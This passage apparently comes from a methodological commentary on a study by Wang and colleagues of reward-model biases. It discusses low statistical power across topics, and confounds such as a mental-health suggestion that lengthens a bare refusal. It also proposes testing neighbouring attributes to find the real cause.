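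A claim about one topic should therefore name it, while a claim about reward in general needs a test across topics and should report the range of effects. Such a test has little power when topics vary this much. With twenty topics, it would reliably detect an average bias only if the bias were about 0.9 points or larger. Wang and colleagues also chose some of their topics to provoke interesting responses, so even a clear average over the twenty wouldn't describe the bias in ordinary use.

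### The wrong description

Finally, the edit may raise the reward for a reason that the description leaves out. Some descriptions are too narrow, such as the one about an invented quotation, which turned out to be a special case of invented detail. Others may name something that only accompanies the real cause. The strongest confirmed bias was toward suggesting a mental health professional to someone who asks about a conspiracy theory. In two of the three example pairs that Wang and colleagues print, the original answer is a bare refusal to help. The rewriter adds a supportive sentence, which lengthens one answer from 5 words to 18. The reward may rise because the answer mentions a professional, or because almost any kind sentence scores higher than a bare refusal.

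The examples for the attribute of describing mistakes that get people caught raise the same doubt, because all three original responses are refusals. Adding the attribute to a five-word answer unavoidably makes it longer and less abrupt, even though nothing is wrong with the rewriting or the p-values.

Testing neighbouring attributes can help separate these explanations. For the mental health suggestion, the neighbours might include advice to talk to a friend, a link to a reliable source, and a polite closing sentence of the same length. If all of them gain about 2.8 points, the description is too narrow. If only the original does, the description is probably about right. Splitting the results by whether the first answer was a refusal would also help, and needs no new data. However, each neighbour is a new candidate, so it must be tested on fresh prompts and included in the correction for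 multiple tests. Someone also has to think of the neighbours, and may miss the real cause.
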